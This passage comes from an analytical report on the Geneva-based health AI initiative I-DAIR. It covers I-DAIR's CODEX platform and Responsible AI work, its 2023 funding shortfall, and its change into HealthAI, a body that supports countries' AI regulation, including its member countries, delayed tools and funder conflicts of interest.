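There are other signs that APHRC took over the program. The centre leads Data Science Without Borders, a Wellcome-funded project with research institutes in Ethiopia and Senegal and a hospital in Cameroon. The project's page *Platforms and Data Harmonization Working Group* lists an upgrade of "the I-DAIR CODEX platform" among its goals and elsewhere calls the program "AP-HRC CODEX". The upgrade would let the platform work with data in the OMOP format, which would remove one obstacle to joint analysis.

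AutoML No-Code is very probably the latest version of CODEX under a new name. The abstract of *A No-Code Predictive Analytics Platform for Public Health Research*, a May preprint (Cygu, Kiragga and Deak, 2026), does not name CODEX, but the same three people described CODEX and developed both programs with researchers at APHRC. Deak had also belonged to I-DAIR's leadership team in Geneva.

Version 2.0.0 can analyse OMOP data and medical images, remove identifying details from records and suggest research questions with a large language model. In November 2025, 21 people from six African institutions tried it at a workshop in Entebbe, Uganda. They applied it to 14 problems, such as predicting stroke outcomes and linking air pollution to deaths. After a two-week course at Kampala International University, 24 of the 26 people who completed a survey said they understood machine learning better.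 Sixteen had never used it before.

Both evaluations relied on questionnaires, so they show that beginners can use the program and like it, but not whether the models were any good. That matters more for this tool than for most software, because a beginner can now produce a professional-looking model without being able to tell when it is wrong. For instance, a model may score well because the data contain a clue that a doctor would not have when making the prediction.

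Software also solves only part of the problem I-DAIR set out to address. The 2025 paper *Data Science Without Borders* found 512 GB of memory at the project's Ethiopian partner, 32 GB at the hospital in Cameroon and only 8 GB, about as much as a basic laptop has, at the Senegalese institute. I-DAIR's idea of supplying a workstation with the software made sense for places like the Senegalese institute, but I-DAIR managed to do so for only one partner.

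### Responsible AI under the IDRC grant

I-DAIR's other main technical project dealt with how researchers can build and use such models responsibly. IDRC funded it through its four-year grant of July 2022. WHO, UNESCO and the OECD had already published principles for AI, and I-DAIR wanted to help researchers in LMICs apply them to work on outbreaks and on sexual, reproductive and maternal health.

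It planned to do this through a "governance mechanism" with three parts:

- a set of principles and rules that countries and institutions could adapt to their own laws and needs
- ways of involving the people whom an AI system affects
- an exchange through which institutions could share solutions that had worked for them

Snène hoped that developing rules together would build trust between institutions, so that they would share data and models more readily. The plan also depended on the platform. I-DAIR intended to record the rules for data and AI at its partners in India, Kenya and Tunisia, compare them with national law and international guidance, and build the results into the nodes.

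In 2023 I-DAIR planned to finish a first version of the mechanism, set up an advisory committee and test the work with researchers at three regional centres that IDRC was establishing in Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the Middle East and North Africa. By February it had an early version of a website, a design for the software behind it and a growing spreadsheet of laws, national AI strategies and toolkits. It intended to link these resources to the stages of a model's development, from choosing the problem to checking the model in use.

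At I-DAIR's board meeting on 27 and 28 February 2023, members questioned what the organisation could offer that others could not. They singled out the Responsible AI project and how the team had developed its metrics. I-DAIR's *Report of the Second Board Meeting* (2023) records a warning against repeating what others had already done. The board also reminded the team that such a project draws its legitimacy from its process and from community partners. The members present included Alain Labrique, director of digital health at WHO, which was among the organisations that had published guidance.

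I-DAIR was already showing the draft website to other groups with IDRC grants, such as The Global Health Network, to find out where their work overlapped. But the board's criticism was fair, at least for the spreadsheet, because a list of existing guidance adds little unless someone keeps it up to date and helps people choose from it.

By the end of 2023, I-DAIR had turned the spreadsheet into a Responsible AI Resource Database and completed several other tools. Its Data Quality Measurement Tool checks the data that go into a model, and researchers and clinicians can use the Collaboratory to discuss and monitor standards for responsible AI. I-DAIR described the data tool as a step towards metrics for responsible AI but did not say how it scores a dataset. The scoring method matters because records can be complete and consistent and still leave out many of the people a model will serve.

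A separate repository matches WHO's regulatory recommendations to existing tools for meeting them. A developer who has to check a model for bias, for example, could look up a toolkit there. The repository was probably I-DAIR's best answer to the board, because it builds on WHO's advice and other people's tools and saves users the work of connecting them.

I-DAIR also hired a gender adviser to develop training on gender equity and inclusion in health AI. The course covers basic concepts, practical tools and ways to design projects that respond to the different needs of women and men. I-DAIR tested it on its own staff and planned to offer it to all the groups in IDRC's programme on AI for global health.

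I-DAIR did not say how many people used any of these tools. Its report for 2023 also did not mention the three-part mechanism, the advisory committee or tests at the regional centres. The Collaboratory and the repository cover some of what the mechanism was supposed to do, but nothing in the report clearly corresponds to the exchange of solutions between institutions.

In September 2023 the board approved a strategy under which I-DAIR would neither set standards nor develop tools for validating AI, according to I-DAIR's *Report of the Fourth Board Meeting* (2023). But the IDRC project continued. The Global Health Network's *HealthAI* lists it under the organisation's new name, with the same two areas of health and the added aim of improving international discussions on regulation.

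## Gill's move to the UN and the change from I-DAIR to HealthAI

In June 2022 UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose Gill as his Envoy on Technology. I-DAIR's annual report dates the appointment to June in one place and July in another, probably because the UN announced it in June and Gill started in July. In 2025 Gill's title changed to Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

### The handover

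Gill left before I-DAIR had a board or was a separate legal entity. Mehdi Snène took over as interim chief executive, and the first board, which had nine members, met in September 2022. Its chair, Christoph Benn, was a doctor who had run external relations at the Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. He had also been one of I-DAIR's senior advisers. One of the board's first tasks was to find a permanent successor to Gill.

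I-DAIR registered as a Swiss foundation on 18 October 2022. Its three funders then examined the new organisation before trusting it with their grants. According to I-DAIR, they were satisfied with its financial rules but asked for more frequent financial reports, a cash-flow forecast and a board member with financial or legal experience. The board appointed Marc Hofstetter, a former deputy executive secretary of Gavi, the vaccine alliance. On 1 February 2023 I-DAIR began operating independently, with its own offices, contracts and bank accounts.

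At the end of that month the board interviewed two candidates for chief executive and unanimously chose Ricardo Baptista Leite, a Portuguese-Canadian doctor who had served four terms in Portugal's parliament. He had also founded UNITE, a network of parliamentarians interested in global health. I-DAIR had agreed in 2022 to develop a course with UNITE. He started on 22 May 2023, and Snène stayed in the leadership team. I-DAIR had gone about ten months without a permanent chief executive, which isn't especially long for replacing a founder, but it was using up its main grants during that time.

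### Visibility at the UN

On 7 September 2022 I-DAIR presented its work at UN headquarters in New York, at an event co-hosted by Switzerland and Singapore and chaired by Abdulla Shahid, the president of the General Assembly. I-DAIR cited the event and Gill's appointment as a sign of its "close alignment with the UN leadership".

Two weeks later I-DAIR ran a session at a science summit held alongside the General Assembly. About 115 people attended, and the invited experts included Gill, in his new role, and Stefan Germann of Fondation Botnar. I-DAIR used the discussion to write a submission to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that UN member states adopted in 2024. *Submission to the Global Digital Compact 2023* (2023) called for investment in research capacity in LMICs and for a shift from adapting foreign AI tools to producing tools locally. It also recommended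 federated systems, which I-DAIR was already trying to build. Many other organisations sent submissions, so it is hard to tell whether I-DAIR's had any effect on the final text.

The attention did not solve I-DAIR's money problem. The only new grant I-DAIR reported to the board in February 2023 was CHF 480,000 from WHO for the work on traditional medicine. Board members also noticed a "disconnect" between I-DAIR's work, which was mostly practical research, and the high-level policy meetings where it was appearing. Gill had built up both sides and was probably best placed to explain how they fitted together.

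### Ten weeks of cash

At the same meeting Anne Hassberger, I-DAIR's chief operating officer, reported that it had spent about 54% of the CHF 10.4 million it had received in three grants. The total matches the grants from Fondation Botnar, Wellcome and IDRC. About CHF 4.8 million was left, and some of that was for the IDRC project, which was due to run until 2026.

I-DAIR had spent CHF 2.8 million in 2022 and budgeted CHF 3.5 million for 2023. It expected to end the year with CHF 656,182 in cash, enough for about ten weeks of planned spending. Fondation Botnar had informally agreed to extend its grant by nine months and Wellcome by a year, but the extensions seem to have given I-DAIR only more time to spend the money. The board considered the finances secure for 2023 and urged the team to apply for new grants for 2024.

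By September the outlook had worsened. The board's new finance and audit committee reported that I-DAIR needed more money to keep operating in 2024, and that staff were planning for several scenarios, including a worst case. The minutes do not describe the worst case, but it presumably meant closure or deep cuts. According to I-DAIR, the board supported being open with staff about it.

Leite also told the board that people outside I-DAIR did not really understand its work or its name. He based this on a survey by I-DAIR, his own conversations with partners and Fondation Botnar's evaluation of its grant. The minutes do not separate these sources or give figures, so it is unclear how much of the criticism came from the evaluation. Leite was arguing for a new name at the time.

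The criticism is still believable, because board members had already questioned I-DAIR's purpose in February, before Leite arrived. They also worried that it was caught between what donors wanted and what communities wanted. Benn replied that I-DAIR had pursued the projects that seemed feasible, and that it now needed to close the outlying projects and find a common theme.

### Why I-DAIR changed course

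Gill's departure contributed less to the change than its timing suggests. The main grants would have run out under him too, and I-DAIR had taken on its wide range of projects while he led it. If he had stayed, he might or might not have raised enough money to continue the research. His departure left I-DAIR without its founder just as it needed a second round of funding, and allowed someone with a different plan to take over.

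Snène had told the board in February that he saw I-DAIR as a "research facilitator for AI". Leite held a three-day strategy retreat with the staff in June, and by mid-July he was proposing a quite different role under the heading "Stamp of Trust", in which I-DAIR would help countries audit and certify AI tools for health and write policies on them. I-DAIR recorded that Leite had aligned the new strategy with Fondation Botnar's evaluation, which was sensible given how much I-DAIR depended on the foundation.

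The rise of AI made Leite's plan easier to promote. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, the European Union was finishing its AI Act, and many governments wanted help with regulation. But the same boom could have justified more spending on research in LMICs, so it does not by itself explain why I-DAIR gave up research. Most likely, I-DAIR had to make a decision in 2023 because it lacked money, and its unclear purpose made it hard to ask funders for more money to continue the same work. Leite then provided the new direction.

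HealthAI gives a more flattering account on its page at The Global Health Network, attributing the new strategy to "the expressed needs of countries" and a lack of effective governance. Countries may well have asked for help, but the board's minutes give more weight to the finances.

### From research to regulation

On 14 and 15 September 2023 the board approved the new strategy, under which I-DAIR would help countries build the capacity to regulate AI in health, using standards and validation tools from bodies such as WHO rather than making its own. The board welcomed the ambition but wanted realistic priorities and a careful order of work, since the field was already competitive.

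An outside communications company helped choose the new name, which had to reflect the focus on AI and the move away from research. I-DAIR announced it on 23 October as "HealthAI – The Global Agency for Responsible AI in Health". HealthAI is a private foundation with no power over regulators or companies, though the word "agency" may suggest a public authority. It kept some projects that suited the strategy, including the IDRC work on responsible AI, and closed others. I-DAIR did not publish a list of the projects kept or closed.

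In December the board approved a plan for 2024 to 2026. In the plan's third year, HealthAI would certify the first participating countries' regulators and launch a Global Regulatory Network (GRN) for them. This does not quite contradict the September decision, because HealthAI would be assessing regulators rather than products. But it would need criteria for a competent regulator. It could have taken these from WHO, though it would still have been judging governments that had no duty to accept its judgement.

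In practice, HealthAI opened the network first. Governments began joining in 2025 by signing agreements, and HealthAI left baseline assessments of their regulation until 2026. It had planned to start certification in 2026 but did not include it among that year's priorities. This made the network much easier to join, but membership is weak evidence of how well a country regulates AI.

HealthAI has also moved closer to judging products. Its *Annual Report 2025* includes plans for a Rapid Review that hospitals, buyers and investors could use to check an AI product against accepted principles. HealthAI describes this as early screening for organisations without a regulatory role, but it comes close to the kind of tool Leite ruled out in 2023.

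### A mostly new staff

The change of purpose also brought new staff. HealthAI had 15 staff at the end of 2024, 11 of whom had joined that year, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. Three of the four senior managers besides Leite were new. Peiling Yap, I-DAIR's chief scientist, kept the same post at HealthAI. The staff grew to 18 in 2025.

HealthAI therefore kept I-DAIR's legal foundation, its board chair and some of its funders, but little of the team that had run the research. The staff turnover made sense for an organisation that now needed experts in regulation, but it left few people who could maintain I-DAIR's software or follow up its studies.

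### Who has joined the network

HealthAI set out to sign agreements with ten "pioneer countries" in 2025. It says it signed seven that year, and it reached ten in July 2026.

| Country | Date given by HealthAI |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 24 June 2025 |
| Vietnam | 24 June 2025 (probably wrong) |
| Singapore | 10 July 2025 |
| India | 4 September 2025 |
| Brazil | 30 October 2025 |
| Indonesia | 20 November 2025 |
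| Zambia | 1 December 2025 |
| Peru | 13 January 2026 |
| Philippines | 22 January 2026 |
| Portugal | 15 July 2026 |

The date for Vietnam conflicts with other details in the same report. HealthAI calls Singapore the first Southeast Asian country to join, but if the date were right, Vietnam would have signed 16 days earlier. The report also places Leite at ceremonies in both London and Hanoi on 24 June. Vietnam more likely signed in September or October. In *G7 France*, HealthAI's article for the June 2026 G7 summit, Leite lists Vietnam between India and Brazil, and the list otherwise follows the order of joining.

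HealthAI's map of countries that joined in 2025 includes Peru, but HealthAI's *What is the GRN?* gives the date as January. Leite's June 2026 list included Portugal among ten governments that had "formally joined", a month before the signing ceremony that HealthAI (2026) reported from Lisbon. Rwanda was due to join in early 2026, along with Peru and the Philippines, but HealthAI does not appear to have announced that Rwanda signed. Leite also left Rwanda out, so the list reaches ten only if Portugal is counted.

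Leite also pointed out that the ten countries have nearly 30% of the world's population. India accounts for more than half of that share. The figure does not measure how many patients benefit from better regulation.

### What a signature commits a government to

The duties HealthAI has described for members are light, although it calls membership an "actionable commitment" rather than a symbol. In HealthAI's *Singapore's Ministry of Health Signs Landmark Agreement to Become Pioneer Country* (2025), the ministry agrees to share information and good practice and to contribute to tools such as a directory of AI products. Peru's agreement sets up a framework for cooperation, under which HealthAI provides technical support and training. The Brazilian newspaper *O Globo* called Brazil's agreement a memorandum of intent. When the Philippines joined, HealthAI wrote that members discuss the benefits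 and risks of AI, exchange knowledge and get access to tools for handling AI products. None of these descriptions mentions a duty to change the law, meet a minimum standard or recognise another member's approvals.

The UK's member is its medicines and devices regulator, and the official who signed for Singapore heads that country's regulator and holds a post in the ministry. A research institute and the government's AI programme signed for India, and data centres in the health ministries signed for Vietnam and Indonesia. The bodies that signed for these three countries do not normally license medical devices. They know the health data systems, so they may still be useful members, but HealthAI will also need the licensing authorities if it wants to change how countries approve AI.

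### Training, tools and the public directory

HealthAI promised to meet several targets in 2025 and early 2026. It met the one for its Community of Practice, a forum for institutions interested in the governance of AI in health, but fell behind on most of its work with regulators.

| Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with ten countries | 2025 | Six or seven by the end of 2025, ten by July 2026 |
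| In-depth training completed in five countries and begun in five more | End of 2025 | First workshop for the network in November 2025 |
| Directory of AI products, test version | Second quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2025, for network members only |
| Navigator, a self-assessment tool for regulators | Third quarter of 2025 | Still planned for 2026 |
| Early warning system for harm from AI | First quarter of 2026 | Testing planned for the first quarter of 2027 |
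| Community of Practice to grow by 40% | 2025 | Grew by 135%, to more than 400 institutions |

The workshop took place in Lusaka, Zambia, on 24 and 25 November 2025, a week before the government signed. Twenty people from nine organisations registered and 15 attended. Most came from the health ministry, the defence force's medical service and two health institutes. HealthAI did not name Zambia's medicines regulator among the main participants, although the regulator had taken part in a visit in December 2024. HealthAI planned to hold workshops in all ten countries in 2026 and to place consultants in them, which it had meant to do in 2025.

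HealthAI reached far more people through meetings and courses that were not specific to the network. In November 2025, 128 people attended the first session of an online course for sub-Saharan Africa, and between 50 and 90 attended each of the other three. The Community of Practice's open meetings drew an average of 65 people. HealthAI's staff also took part in about 59 events that year. HealthAI was very good at getting governments and experts to talk for an organisation of 18 people, but it had barely started training regulators.

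The public directory has a longer history of delay. In 2024 HealthAI planned a "Global Public Repository of Validated AI Solutions". By 2025 this had become a directory of registered products, a more modest and accurate name. It lists AI medical products that a national authority has approved and shows where else they are approved. A regulator in Zambia could use it to see whether another country has already approved a product. HealthAI does not test the products, and approval abroad does not show that a product works on Zambian patients.

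HealthAI built the first version of its directory, the *Global Directory (β-Version)*, with data from the United States, which is not a member of the network. It limited access to testers and planned to add other countries' data as they joined. It then scheduled a public launch for its Global Governance Forum in London on 18 November 2026, more than a year after the test version was originally due.

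The launch very probably went ahead. HealthAI's *Global Public Directory* gives 18 November as the date the directory opened to the public, and HealthAI (2026) reports that more than 250 people from 46 countries took part in the forum. But HealthAI had posted the notice about the directory by 17 November, and the forum's programme lists the launch only as planned. HealthAI also called the directory a beta in the programme and version 1.0 on its own page, so it probably has gaps.

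### Funders and conflicts of interest

Fondation Botnar kept funding the organisation after it dropped research. HealthAI named the foundation among eight funders at the end of 2024 and thanked it for continued support in 2025. Aline Cossy-Gantner, the foundation's chief development officer, joined HealthAI's Funders' Council when it first met in June 2025, and HealthAI still listed her as a member a year later. IDRC also remained a funder, but HealthAI did not name Wellcome among its funders in either year. The annual reports do not list how much each funder gave, so it is unclear from them whether HealthAI still depends on Fondation Botnar as heavily as I-DAIR did.

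Most of the other funders in 2024 were governments. The UK, Norway, Singapore and New Zealand contributed, as did the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the German drug company Merck KGaA. In 2025 HealthAI added two more corporate funders, Johnson & Johnson and the cloud provider Amazon Web Services. Taking money from Amazon was a noticeable change, because I-DAIR had avoided commercial cloud providers.

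The companies have an interest in the rules that HealthAI helps governments write. Easier approval could bring Johnson & Johnson's products to market sooner, and the spread of medical AI creates demand for Amazon's computing services. HealthAI has a reason to please the companies even if nobody asks it to.

HealthAI's main answer is that industry gives it little money, less than 2% of its support according to its *Join Our Supporters*. HealthAI could probably manage without any one company's money. The Funders' Council is also only advisory, and its chair sits on HealthAI's board without a vote.

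The council nevertheless gives companies more access than their share of the money would suggest. Two of the five inaugural members named in HealthAI's *Partnering for Progress* come from companies. Carla Cartwright leads global digital and regulatory policy at Johnson & Johnson, and Christian Wickert leads global digital policy at Merck KGaA. Both jobs probably involve influencing rules on technology. HealthAI also says that the council lets funders "formally contribute to strategic decisions", which suggests that they do more than advise.

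Governments can have conflicts of interest too. Raymond Chua, who signed Singapore's agreement and heads the country's regulator, became chair of the Funders' Council in November 2025. His ministry therefore pays HealthAI, receives its help and has a non-voting seat on its board. These ties could make it awkward for HealthAI to criticise Singapore's regulation, for example in a baseline assessment.

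In July 2023 I-DAIR had a policy on preventing conflicts of interest ready for its finance committee to approve. HealthAI's code of conduct came into force in 2025. HealthAI also planned to finish a policy on accepting gifts that year, but did not report doing so in its 2025 annual report. Such a policy would be most useful if it barred funders from discussions about rules or products in which they have a stake. There is no public evidence that a funder has changed HealthAI's advice, but outsiders would struggle to detect such a change, because much of the advice goes to governments in private.
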